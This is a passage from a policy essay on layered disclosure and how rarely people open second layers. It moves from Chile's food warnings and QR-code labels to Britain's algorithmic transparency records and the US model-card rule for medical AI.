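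Recipe changes therefore account for 21 of the 46 cents, nearly half the benefit. An experiment that puts labels on existing products would miss that half. Both amounts are small, but the average customer spends only $25 a year on cereal. The model also suggests that warnings achieved only 8% of the gain that perfect information would bring.

In the model, the extra gain from new recipes comes from calories, not sugar. Companies cut enough sugar from some cereals to remove their warnings, but adding these cereals to the unlabelled group raised that group's average sugar content. Shoppers who chose a cereal without a warning could therefore get more sugar than they expected from the lack of a warning.

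In the model, the best sugar limit for cereal warnings depends on whether companies change their recipes. If recipes were fixed, the best limit would be 16.5 grams per 100 grams, where the warning gives shoppers the most information. When companies can reformulate, the best limit is 8.5 grams, because it pushes them to cut more sugar. The gain to shoppers is then 20% larger. Chile's final limit of 10 grams is close to the 8.5-gram limit.

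These results assume that companies can change a recipe without changing the taste, which is more plausible for sweetened cereal than for cake. The model explains why some companies fought the law. Those that sold cereals people wrongly thought were healthy had the most to lose, and some firms lost more than a fifth of their profits. The model also predicts that companies are most likely to change the recipes of these cereals.

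### Would companies disclose without a rule?

According to one economic theory, governments need not force companies to disclose quality. Hotz and Xiao trace it to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who reached it independently in 1981. Suppose five salad dressings have 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 grams of fat per serving, and shoppers want less fat. If no bottle has a label, shoppers assume each dressing has the average, 10 grams. The makers of the 2-gram and 6-gram dressings therefore gain by printing their figures. Shoppers now know that the other three average 14 grams, so the maker of the 10-gram dressing gains by printing its figure too. The remaining two average 16 grams, so the maker of the 14-gram dressing does the same. Only the 18-gram dressing is left without a label, and shoppers can infer that it has the most fat.

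Economists call this unravelling. It requires that makers can prove their figures cheaply, and that shoppers notice a missing label and assume the worst about the product. The second condition is hard to meet, since most shoppers don't look for nutrition information on a given purchase. One of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's (2010) review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, is why unravelling so often fails in practice.

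American nutrition labels were mostly voluntary until 1994. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared salad dressing labels and supermarket sales before and after labelling became mandatory. Every low-fat dressing already had a label and most of the fattier ones did not, as the theory of unravelling predicts. But the unravelling was incomplete, as the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat, and the fattiest lost a significant share of their sales once labels were required.

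Sales changed after the new labels appeared, so shoppers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles. If they had, they would have learned nothing from the labels. Under voluntary disclosure, shoppers could pick out the low-fat dressings, but they could tell fatty dressings from very fatty ones only once labels were mandatory.

### Side effects

Companies respond to what the label measures, which is not always what the rule is meant to improve. When yoghurts cluster at 9.9 grams of sugar, just below the limit, the limit has worked, but a shopper who takes "no warning" to mean "low in sugar" is mistaken. Interviews in Chile suggested that shoppers did not realise products might be this close to the limits.

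Replacing sugar is often easier than making food less sweet. Barahona and colleagues checked the ingredients of 17 cereals with new recipes and found that 47% had started to use the sweetener maltitol, 35% stevia and 29% sucralose. Across Chilean food, about a third of products that cut sugar added a calorie-free sweetener, according to work that Rebolledo and colleagues cite. The drinks people bought were as sweet as before. Whether that is a problem depends on the long-term effects of sweeteners, which the octagons don't cover.

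Some cereals also became saltier, with median sodium rising from 183 to 275 milligrams per 100 grams while their sugar fell. That is still well under the sodium limit of 400, so most makers could add salt to make up for lost flavour without getting another warning.

The American nutrition panel may have made food less nutritious. Moorman, Ferraro and Huber (2012), in *Unintended Nutrition Consequences*, compared brands in 30 product categories before and after the panel became mandatory, using products not covered by the rule as a control group. The nutritional quality of the regulated brands fell relative to the control group, and their taste improved. Companies may have judged that shoppers still cared more about flavour, even though they could now compare nutrition. The panel also set no limits for companies to stay under, so a slightly healthier recipe brought no visible reward.

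Labels can also affect competition. An INFORMS press release, *Study Finds New Nutrition Labels Inadvertently Hurt Competition in Food Industry* (2005), describes research by Christine Moorman's team at Duke University that found more companies with small market shares left food categories after May 1994. The cost of testing and relabelling may be harder for small firms to bear, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the labels caused the exits.

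### What reformulation needs

A company has little reason to change its product unless some customers care about what the label reveals. The cases suggest four other conditions: the attribute can be measured, companies can reach the threshold, a cheap substitute exists, and someone checks.

Two laboratories measuring the sodium in a sausage should get nearly the same result, while there would be far more room to argue about whether the sausage is "wholesome". Chile's limits also apply per 100 grams or 100 millilitres, so a company cannot avoid a warning by declaring a smaller serving.

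For a warning label to change a recipe, its threshold has to be close enough for the maker to think it worth reaching. A quarter of Chilean sweets have at least 65 grams of sugar per 100 grams, and no plausible recipe would bring those under the limit of 10. A maker who cut the sugar to 50 grams would pay for the change and still have to print the warning. Chile's staged limits solved this problem for yoghurts, but not for sausages. A tax on each gram of sugar would reward every reduction. In the model by Barahona and colleagues, such a tax cuts sugar intake by 31% more than labels do, though shoppers pay for it and gain less overall.

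The availability of cheap substitutes explains much of the remaining variation in how companies change their products. Sweeteners can replace sugar in a drink, but in a biscuit sugar also provides bulk and browning. Saturated fat often comes from ingredients such as milk and oil, so companies cannot easily remove it. In Chile, the share of products high in saturated fat fell by only 4.7 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for sugar. The share of ready meals high in saturated fat doubled, from 15% to 30%.

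The last condition is the least studied. Nearly all the evidence on Chilean recipes comes from the figures companies print on their own packs. *Changes in Nutrient Declaration after the Food Labeling and Advertising Law* puts compliance with the country's food label rules at about 70% to 80%. A company whose yoghurt contains 10.3 grams of sugar can avoid the warning by changing the recipe or by printing 9.9 on the pack, and printing 9.9 is cheaper unless someone tests the yoghurt.

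## What happens when the detail is moved to a second layer?

People usually don't open the second layer. In a European experiment, shoppers opened a food label's second layer 24% of the time, and in a Barcelona supermarket fewer than 1 in 1,000 customers scanned a code for more information. Moving facts off the pack also left the European shoppers knowing less about the products. A second layer can still be useful to researchers and journalists, who may pass on what they read, but only if it contains the facts they need.

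### Does a front label lead people to the panel?

Shoppers can see the second layer of a food label just by turning the pack over. A front-of-pack label might prompt them to do this by reminding them about nutrition, or it might give them enough information that they don't bother.

In *The impact of health claims on consumer search and product evaluation outcomes*, Roe, Levy and Derby (1999) studied how shoppers recruited in malls responded to health and nutrient claims on packs. When a pack carried a claim, people tended to look only at the front. Those who looked only at the front, or who saw a claim, thought better of the product and gave the claim more weight than the nutrition panel. They also rated the product higher on health attributes that the claim did not mention.

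Manufacturers write claims to sell food, so a neutral label may work differently. In *To See or Not to See*, 55 people handled boxes of invented cereals and crackers for 20 seconds each, as if considering buying them. Half the boxes had a traffic-light label on the front. Participants spent 5.2 seconds on the nutrition panel of cereal boxes with the label and 6.2 seconds on boxes without it, and they went back to the panel less often when the label was there. On cracker boxes, they spent 5 seconds on the panel with or without the label.

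For both foods, the front label delayed the first look at the panel from 7.5 seconds to 9.3. This made little difference in the experiment, where nearly everyone reached the panel within the 20 seconds, but it could matter to a shopper in a hurry. However, participants spent longer looking at nutrition information overall when there was a front label (6.1 seconds against 5.2).

The paper also describes a 2014 experiment by Turner and colleagues that suggests the opposite. People shopping on a computer for someone who liked healthy food looked more at both the front label and the panel, so the label did not seem to replace the panel. But both were on the screen together, so participants could look at the panel without any effort, and they had a reason to do so.

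Reading both layers does not necessarily improve people's judgements. Bossuyt, Custers and colleagues (2021), in *Nutri-Score and Nutrition Facts Panel through the Eyes of the Consumer*, asked 398 people in Belgium to rate the healthiness of 20 products from 1 to 5. Participants saw the products with a Nutri-Score grade, a nutrition panel, both or neither. Ratings were most accurate with the grade alone and slightly less accurate when the panel was added. With the panel alone, they were no more accurate than with neither label. The one clear exception was Diet Coke, whose panel is close to zero on every line.

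The test favoured the grade, because Bossuyt and colleagues used the Nutri-Score itself as the right answer. A participant who saw the letter already had that answer, so reading the panel could only make her answer worse. The result suggests that people struggle to turn a table of figures into an overall judgement, even when the table is in front of them. It doesn't show that the panel is useless to someone who wants to know about salt.

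### A European experiment with QR codes

A QR code on a pack opens a web page that can hold far more information than the label, but the reader has to scan the code with a phone rather than just turn the pack over. *Using QR codes to access food information* (2023), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested the effect of replacing part of the printed label with a code.

The researchers recruited 3,420 people in Spain, Germany and Bulgaria, with a spread of ages, regions and education levels. Participants chose between pairs of food products online, across many kinds of food. Some products had a "paper" label that showed all the information, and others had a "hybrid" label that showed some of it only after participants clicked a QR code. Incentives gave participants some reason to take the choices seriously.

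On average, participants opened the codes 24% of the time. 37% never opened one, and 4% opened every one. The other 59% opened some of them, and their average rate must have been about

(24 − 4) ÷ 59 ≈ 34%

so even people who were willing to use the codes skipped about two in three. Participants took longer to choose when products had hybrid labels, and they knew less about the products afterwards. The researchers concluded that replacing printed information with QR codes has a negative effect on consumers.

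Participants were just as likely to choose a product with a hybrid label as one with a paper label. A company that moves facts behind a code may therefore lose no customers. The finding also counts against the theory of unravelling, which assumes that shoppers are suspicious of missing information.

The rate in a shop would probably be lower than 24%. Participants only had to click on the screen, while shoppers would have to find a phone and scan the packet. Participants were also taking part in a study about food choices, with no other shoppers waiting for them to move.

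### Scanning in real shops

Researchers in Barcelona measured scanning in an ordinary supermarket. They hung nine banners in the alcohol section, each with a health warning in large text and a large QR code that led to a government website about the harms of alcohol. In one week the shop had 7,079 customers, counted by receipts, and six of them scanned a code:

6 ÷ 7,079 ≈ 0.00085, or 0.085%

The researchers also gave a rate of 2.6 per 1,000 among customers who bought alcohol, which is three times the rate for all customers because the denominator is smaller. Assuming both rates use the same six scans, there were about 2,300 alcohol buyers (6 ÷ 0.0026). The higher rate is closer to the share of the intended audience that the codes reached. Neither rate is exact, since a customer could scan a code and then decide not to buy wine, which would add a scan but not a buyer.

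The experimental rate of 24% is nearly 300 times the Barcelona rate for all customers. The subject may explain part of the difference, because people buying alcohol for the evening may not want to read about its harms. The banners also gave the main warning in large print, so customers could read it without scanning anything.

Effort is another part of the explanation. Genetic Literacy Project's *Many shoppers won't use QR codes to access GMO food label information* (2019) describes a study in which University of Delaware researchers offered people additional product information in three ways. Only 1% opened it when they had to scan a QR code with their own phone, compared with 20% when they had a web link to click and over 50% when the researchers supplied a scanner. The rate for one kind of second layer is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

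Printing a web address on the product has not worked much better. Australian drinks companies voluntarily used a "Get the facts" logo that pointed people to an industry website. Coomber, Martino and colleagues (2015), in *Do consumers ‘Get the facts’?*, surveyed 561 people aged 18 to 45. None recalled the logo unprompted, although a quarter recognised it when they saw it, and 7.3% said they had ever visited the website.

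Industry surveys report much more favourable results. spiritsEUROPE's *Digital labels* (2022) reports that 75% of 5,000 people in five European countries had scanned a QR code on food or drink, and that nearly half did so regularly. spiritsEUROPE, which represents spirits makers, had helped launch a platform for digital labels a year earlier and used the results to call for digital labels in EU food law.

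The 75% could be accurate and still be compatible with very low access rates, because it counts anyone who has ever scanned a code. Suppose a shopper scans one in every 300 codes she comes across. The chance that she has scanned at least one after 415 packs is

1 − (299/300)^415 ≈ 0.75

So three quarters of such shoppers would truthfully say yes, even though each of them scans only one code in 300. This doesn't explain the people who say they scan regularly. They may be exaggerating, as people do about reading the nutrition panel, or they may be including codes on menus and loyalty offers.

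### The American dispute over bioengineered food

Whether people open a second layer is a question that has come before US courts. A 2016 law requires companies to disclose bioengineered food (broadly, food containing genetic material modified in a laboratory). The disclosure can be text, a symbol or a digital link. If companies use a link, the pack must say "Scan here for more food information", and the disclosure must be on the first page that opens, with no marketing around it.

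Congress required a study of whether shoppers could use such links, and told the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to add other options if they could not. For USDA's *Study of Electronic or Digital Link Disclosure* (2017), researchers talked at length with 40 people who wanted to know whether their food was bioengineered. All 40 either failed to recognise the digital link on a pack or did not connect it with food information. Many people assumed the codes were for marketing or for the industry's own use. When researchers watched people try to scan, 85% struggled with the apps, including people who were comfortable with technology. None of the 42 shops the researchers visited had a scanner customers could use to read the links.

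The same study also included an online discussion with 994 people, 62% of whom raised no problem that might keep them from the information. As with label reading, people expected to do better than the interviewees did when researchers watched them. But the two groups differed, because the researchers deliberately held the interviews in places where they expected difficulty, such as areas with slow internet, while everyone in the online discussion had a device and a connection. The packs also did not yet carry the wording required by law.

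USDA concluded that education, better apps and options such as text messages could overcome the problems. Its later rule let companies disclose by QR code or text message. Retailers and consumer groups sued in 2020, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Provisions of USDA’s Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule*. The lower court sent the digital options back to the agency but left them in force. On 31 October 2025 a unanimous appeals panel held that the lower court should have struck the options down, as FDLI's *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* explains.

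The appeals court reasoned that the digital option did not give consumers sufficient access, given the obstacles USDA itself had found in 2017 (Hogan Lovells' *appellate court invalidates key elements of bioengineered food disclosure standard regulations*). In August 2026 a judge confirmed that companies cannot comply through QR codes alone. USDA must rewrite the standard before 2028, and the judge refused its request for another year (Zimmerman, 2026, *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*).

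The rulings concern one statute that specifically addresses access, so they don't restrict digital labels in general. But they show how a disclosure rule can be unlawful even if every company publishes the required fact.

### Links and layers in software

People often open the second layer no more frequently in software than in shops, even though software removes most of the practical obstacles. The reader is already at a screen, and the second layer is one click away.

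In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. They were testing the argument that a minority of informed customers can protect everyone else, because companies have to offer fair terms to keep the informed ones. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Even if every visitor was a retail shopper, that would be about 50 to 100 people, or roughly one for each company, which seems too few to put much pressure on a seller.

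In NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print*, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler says that making the contracts more prominent did not attract significantly more readers. This differs from the Delaware result, where easier access raised the rate from 1% to over 50%. Software licences are long and hard to follow, and shoppers cannot negotiate clauses they dislike. Making a document easier to open seems to help only when people expect to find something useful in it.

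Privacy policies offer a closer parallel to a layered factsheet. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2009) tested how well 749 internet users understood the policies of six companies in different formats. One format, the layered policy, put a short form with standardised sections in front of the full text. Participants with layered policies answered faster than those with ordinary text, but less accurately. They may have answered from the short form when the fact they needed was only in the full text.

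Standardisation itself was probably not the problem, because another standardised format, Privacy Finder, helped people answer the harder questions more accurately than ordinary text did. Still, McDonald and colleagues found that people could not reliably understand companies' practices in any format, and that they disliked all the formats about equally.

Apple has required privacy labels for apps in its App Store since December 2020. According to research summarised by Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, some users found the labels helpful, but most still thought them too long, complex or confusing. Others found them misleading because developers had not described their data practices accurately. A short label can therefore fail in much the same way as a long one, and users cannot easily tell whether it is accurate.

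Caven and colleagues tested security labels for connected devices, such as cameras and thermostats. They asked 500 Americans to pick the most secure of four products, using each of four label designs in turn. Two of the designs had a working QR code that linked to more detail.

| Label | What the first layer shows | QR code | Picked the most secure product | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-Lock | A rating of up to five locks | Yes | 88% | 19 seconds |
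| Nutrition-style | A list of security and privacy practices | Yes | 52% | 48 seconds |
| Graded shield | One of five levels, from bronze to diamond | No | 46% | 20 seconds |
| Binary | A shield for products that meet a minimum standard | No | 21% | 22 seconds |

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Participants who saw the binary shield could only guess, since it does not distinguish between products that pass. The graded shield contained the answer, but nobody had told participants that diamond ranks above platinum.

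Each participant saw 24 codes, which makes 12,000 chances to open the second layer. The researchers recorded 42 page views:

42 ÷ 12,000 = 0.35%

With the five locks, most people didn't need the second layer for this task. But participants hardly used the codes on the nutrition-style label either, even though about half of them chose the wrong product. They may not have realised their mistake. That label took the most effort to use, but it also left them believing that they had chosen more accurately.

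The trouble with scanning apps in USDA's 2017 study is no longer much of an explanation, because nearly 94% of participants in the newer study knew that their phone could read QR codes. But they had to pick up a phone while working at a computer, which they might not bother to do for a survey. When asked, 45 people said they had used a code, slightly more than the number of page views, perhaps because some scanned one without following the link.

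An access rate needs to specify whether it counts people or occasions. The 42 views represent 0.35% of occasions, but if each came from a different person, 8.4% of participants opened the second layer at least once. The share of people is the right measure if one visit is enough to learn how a product works, while the share of occasions is better when each product has its own facts to check, as it did here.

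### What a low access rate does to the effect

When a fact appears only in the second layer, the share of users it informs is at most the access rate times the share of openers who understand it. If 60% of openers understand the page, the European access rate gives

0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144, or 14%

The 60% is an assumption, but it is close to the share of American adults who correctly answered the harder questions about the ice cream label. If the page were rewritten so that everyone understood it, the result would rise only to 24%. Putting the fact in the first layer could do more, although many people would still miss it.

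A low access rate also makes the effect of the second layer very hard to measure. If reading a page changes people's choices by d standard deviations, and the page does nothing to those who don't open it, the average effect is a × d, where a is the access rate. By a common rule of thumb, a trial with two groups needs about 16 ÷ (average effect)² people in each. If d is 0.2 and everyone reads the page, each group needs 16 ÷ 0.04 = 400 people. With an access rate of 24%, the average effect falls to 0.048 and each group needs about 6,900 people, which is about 17 times (1 ÷ a²) as many.

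| Second layer | Access rate | Informed, if 60% understand | People needed in a trial, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the European online experiment | 24% | 14% | 17 |
| Web link in the Delaware study | 20% | 12% | 25 |
| QR code in the Delaware study | 1% | 0.6% | 10,000 |
| Code on a security label | 0.35% | 0.2% | 82,000 |
| Software licence | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.06% to 0.12% | 250,000 to 1 million |
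| Code in the Barcelona supermarket | 0.085% | 0.05% | 1.4 million |

The trials at the bottom of this table are too large to be practical, and a trial of ordinary size would find no effect there even if the page completely changed the mind of everyone who read it. A better design gives both groups the same link with different pages behind it, and compares only the people who click. At an access rate of 24%, this requires about 1,700 people in each group instead of 6,900. Comparing people who open the page with people who don't would be misleading, because those who open it were probably more interested to begin with.

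The formula assumes that people who open the second layer are typical users, which probably makes layering look worse than it is. Calorie labels on menus cut the average meal by 11 calories. If a restaurant chain moved the numbers behind a link that 24% of customers opened, multiplying the two would give a cut of 2.6 calories. But only about 6% of customers in the English study used the printed numbers to choose their food. If all of them were among the 24% who opened the link, the labels would keep their full effect.

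This self-selection can only partly make up for how few people open the second layer. In the European experiment, the people who cared most could click, but participants still knew less on average. People also cannot always tell when the second layer matters to them. For example, the tenant with a scanned contract has no reason to open LeaseReader's second layer if the first does not mention scans.

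### Can experts read the second layer for everyone else?

Supporters of layering can reply that the second layer is mainly for journalists, regulators and researchers, who can read it and tell everyone else. If a product has a million users and 1 in 1,000 opens the details, 1,000 people see them, but a single newspaper article that reaches 2% of users would inform 20,000. These readers differ from the informed minority in the licence study, who could only decline to buy the product themselves.

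Research on Chilean food shows how specialists can use the detailed figures. They could have learned from the black octagons alone that many yoghurts had dropped below the sugar limit, but the printed figures let them see that some had stopped just below it. Few shoppers would have spotted that pattern by reading one pack at a time.

Expert readers depend on what companies put in the second layer, and without rules it may be of little use to them. *Quick response codes in the breakfast cereal aisle* (Bathie and colleagues, 2026) examined where the QR codes on Australian cereals lead. BakeryandSnacks' *QR codes on-pack* reports that 16% of the 483 cereals had a code, that every code led to a brand-owned website, and that none gave the full nutrition panel. Of the linked pages, 80% had recipes, 71% made health or nutrition claims, and a third linked to a place to buy the product.

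Shoppers there lose nothing for now, because the panel is still on the pack. But the European Union already lets wine makers give some nutrition information electronically. A web page is also harder to supervise than a printed label, because a company can change it overnight, so a journalist who checks a claim can't assume that customers will later see the same page. The American rule that the page must show the disclosure first and carry no marketing deals with part of this problem, but shoppers may still not scan the code.

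### Can apps and AI assistants read it?

A phone app or AI assistant could read the second layer every time, even when the user lacks the time or interest. Some people already use scanning apps. In the survey for the spirits industry, half of the respondents said they used apps for food and drink products (Appinio's *Overview of Results*, 2022), though not necessarily to check nutrition.

An AI assistant might also choose which details to pass on. If a tenant mentioned that her contract is a scan, the assistant could find the 22% error rate on page seven of the factsheet and tell her about it. A fixed first layer cannot do this because it shows everyone the same few lines.

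How well this works depends partly on whether the AI reads the details or guesses them. Berengueres asked two AI agents, Strawberry and OpenAI's Atlas, to pick which of two foods had less sugar, using only photographs of the front of the pack. They were right in 80 of 90 comparisons (88.9%) for products from Australia, Kazakhstan and the United States, but in only 25 of 42 (59.5%) for Swedish products, which is not clearly better than chance.

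Berengueres attributes the drop to a lack of Swedish products in the agents' training data. The Swedish pairs were also harder because the products' sugar contents were closer together. They ranged from 2% to 25%, with an orange drink at 7% and a yoghurt at 8%, whereas those of the products from Kazakhstan ranged from 0% to 56%. The test used only 25 products, so a few close pairs could account for much of the difference.

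The test shows what may happen when an assistant answers without the second layer. It does not measure how accurately AI reads a nutrition panel, because the agents never saw one. A shopper who asks about an unfamiliar product could get a guess that sounds like a fact. Published figures would let the shopper check the answer and let a regulator measure how often assistants are wrong. The use of AI assistants therefore makes it more important to publish the details, even if hardly any people open them.

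They do not remove the access rate from the calculation, though. Suppose that 20% of tenants ask an assistant about LeaseReader's factsheet, that it reports the relevant figure correctly 95% of the time, and that 80% of the tenants understand the answer. The share informed is then

0.2 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 0.15, or 15%

which is hardly more than the 14% for people who open the page themselves at the European rate. A perfect assistant would raise it only to 16%. The larger gain would come from assistants that check the factsheet without being asked, such as when a tenant first uploads her contract.

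## Which layered factsheets for AI exist, and who has to publish them?

Governments require several kinds of AI factsheet, but few reach the people an AI system affects unless those people look for them. Britain's standard for public-sector algorithms has the clearest two-tier design and had 125 published records in 2026. The United States has required factsheets for predictive tools in medical software since January 2025, but the requirement ends on 28 December 2026. One reason officials gave for ending it is that clinicians rarely opened the factsheets.

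### What members of the public wanted to know

The British standard drew on a small study of what people want to know when a public body uses an algorithm. For BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), researchers recruited 36 people with varied backgrounds and attitudes to technology, 32 of whom finished the study. Over four weeks, participants answered questions online and joined video discussions in groups of six. They considered three examples: software that scores video job interviews, software that predicts where police officers will be needed, and a car park system that reads number plates.

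Hardly any participants knew that public bodies used algorithms, though a few remembered the one that had set school-leavers' exam grades in 2020. As they learned more, they wanted a great deal of information, including results from pilot studies and where a human steps in. They became more selective once they thought about how they would come across the information in daily life. One participant suggested, "Just have a basic leaflet and then make the detail available online."

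The groups settled on two tiers. Tier one would describe the algorithm and its purpose and give a way to find out more or ask a question. Tier two would repeat this and add information on data privacy, the data sets behind the algorithm, human oversight, risks, impact, the companies involved and technical details.

Participants also wanted the public body to actively tell those affected about tier one, for example by letter or on a sign, and to put tier two on a website. They wanted more active notice when the stakes were higher. They thought a website was enough for the car park, but that job applicants should learn about the algorithm before deciding whether to apply. They gave the hiring software an average trust score of 3.9 out of 10.

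The participants did not expect to read much of the information themselves. Most thought they would look only if they had a problem, and they expected journalists and researchers to examine the rest for them. Yet 12 of the 32 chose simple information about decisions that affect them as the most important kind of access, 10 chose detailed technical information about those decisions, and only three chose detailed information for experts. Some came to think expert access mattered more after they worked on realistic examples and saw how little they would read.

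BritainThinks warns against generalising from such a small sample. The participants had also been paid to spend a month on the subject, so ordinary users are probably even less interested. BritainThinks expected that publishing information would do little by itself to improve public knowledge or trust, because few people would know to look for it. Information also doesn't always build trust. One man rated his trust in the hiring software 2 out of 10 at the start and 1 at the end.

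### The British standard

The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. In the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), tier 1 is a single summary sheet for the general public. Tier 2 has eight sheets for specialists such as journalists, academic researchers and other public bodies. Organisations have to complete both tiers.

| Part of the record | What the organisation fills in |
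|---|---|
| Tier 1: summary | Name of the tool, short description, web link, contact address |
| Tier 2: owner and responsibility | Team and senior official in charge, outside suppliers and their role |
| Tier 2: description and rationale | How the tool works, its expected benefits, what it replaced, alternatives considered |
| Tier 2: deployment context | How the tool fits into a decision, human review, staff training, appeals |
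| Tier 2: tool specification | Technical design, inputs and outputs, maintenance |
| Tier 2: model specification | The models inside the tool and how well they perform |
| Tier 2: development data | Data used to build and test the models |
| Tier 2: operational data | Data the tool uses in service |
| Tier 2: risks | Known risks, steps to reduce them, impact assessments |

Camden Council in London, for example, has published a record for RentSense, a tool that helps it identify tenants who are falling behind on rent and need support. A tenant can learn from the summary that the tool exists and what it is for. If she gets a letter about her rent and wants to know why, she has to look in tier 2, even though her questions are not a specialist's. There, the operational data sheet should cover the information that RentSense uses about her, and the deployment context should cover whether a member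 of staff checks the tool's output and how she can challenge a decision.

For most people, even tier 1 is a second layer, because it is the top of a record in an online repository. A tenant who has never heard of RentSense has no reason to search there. BritainThinks' participants wanted public bodies to bring the short version to the people affected. The standard gives public bodies a short text that they could put in a letter, but publishing the record does not send it to anyone.

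The standard was voluntary at first, and most public bodies, like American food makers before 1994, did not disclose until they had to. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. So only about six existed in May 2024, two and a half years after the launch. The government had begun to make the standard mandatory for central departments in March 2024.

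*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the total at 125 in 2026. It also reports that the government met its main target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by that March.

The target did not cover the many public bodies attached to departments, or tools that departments identified after March 2025. A tool is in scope if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if members of the public interact with it directly. Each department makes its own list of these tools. Outsiders can count the published records but not the tools a department overlooked or wrongly left out, so nobody can calculate a reliable compliance rate from the repository.

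The departments also supply the facts. They send completed templates to a central team, which publishes them. The team has revised the template to reduce the number of drafts. This process can catch a blank field or an unclear answer, but it does not independently test whether the tool is as accurate as its owner believes. The government published an evaluation of the standard in 2026.

### Model cards in American medical software

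American hospitals use software to predict things like which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the record systems that contain many of these tools. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software. ONC can therefore reach most of the market without a law that binds every developer.

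From January 2025, developers of certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, lists the main topics:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performs
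- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. Officials and journalists called the attributes a model card, and some compared it to a nutrition label.

The rule allowed layering but did not require a summary. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had to describe the attributes in plain language, and users could reach these descriptions "via direct display, drill down, or link out", so a developer could put all 31 attributes behind a link. A nurse might then see a sepsis alert but no indication that the tool performed worse for patients like hers. The card was for the software's users, so the rule gave patients no right to see it.

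### Why the requirement is ending

ONC proposed to remove the model cards in December 2025, as part of a wider rule called HTI-5. A letter from the California Department of Justice (2026), which opposed the change, sets out ONC's four reasons:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information.
- The expected savings and benefits had not appeared.
- Other companies that make medical AI do not have to meet the same requirement.
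- Removing the burden would encourage innovation.

On the first point, ONC wrote that there was "no publicly available evidence" that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. The lack of published counts does not show that nobody did. Developers could have measured how often users opened the cards, as researchers did with the QR codes on security labels, and the proposal would then have rested on a measured rate. A low rate would not be surprising, because people rarely open a second layer elsewhere.

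ONC's second reason has a similar weakness. ONC cited a lack of published research showing that the cards had helped hospitals evaluate AI or use it well. But the cards had been mandatory for less than a year when ONC made the proposal, which is hardly enough time to design, run and publish a study.

The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. If two companies sold similar sepsis tools to the same hospital, one as part of a certified record system and the other separately, only the first would have to supply the card. Requiring the card from both would also remove the difference, but ONC's authority here comes from certification, so it could not simply impose that requirement itself.

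ONC finalised the rule on 26 October 2026. It had proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. It removed only 14, but still dropped the model cards and the related risk-management duties. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC cited three reasons in the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule. The rule itself, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), also argues more generally that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give hospitals more choice.

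Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives the expected savings from the whole rule as $108.1 million a year. ONC assumed that these would continue forever and discounted them at 7%, which gives

108.1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,544 million dollars

or roughly the $1.55 billion in the headline. This total includes every criterion that ONC removed or revised, many of which concern older technology and have nothing to do with AI. It is therefore no guide to what the model cards cost.

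The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with a few provisions following on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The model-card requirement is therefore still formally in force in early December 2026, and it will have lasted just under two years.

### The case for keeping the cards

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, based much of his objection on an inquiry into hospitals that his office began in 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was fair. They generally knew little about how it worked, because the seller treated the details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but had not checked whether this reduced bias.

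An algorithm used across the United States shows what a specialist might learn from a card. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for extra care, and it measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment. A 2019 study in *Science* showed that it underestimated the needs of Black patients, because they often had less access to care and so had cost less. A card stating that the tool predicted cost would not have proved bias, but it would have given an analyst a reason to check for it. A doctor in the middle of a shift would be much less likely to make that connection.

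The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. But the respondents were members of a group that promotes responsible medical AI, and surveys of food shoppers show that people who call information important don't always read it. The coalition had also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, which is better evidence of demand. Neither figure measures how often anyone opened the cards that ONC required, so the letter does not refute ONC's claim about clinicians.

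A more persuasive reply is that clinicians were the wrong people to count. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the card's real readers are the hospital staff who buy AI tools and oversee their safety. One committee might read a card once and make a decision that affects thousands of patients. If a hospital has 2,000 clinicians and only five committee members read every card, the access rate is 0.25%, yet the cards could inform every purchase. The argument would be stronger with evidence that committees rejected or changed tools because of what they read.

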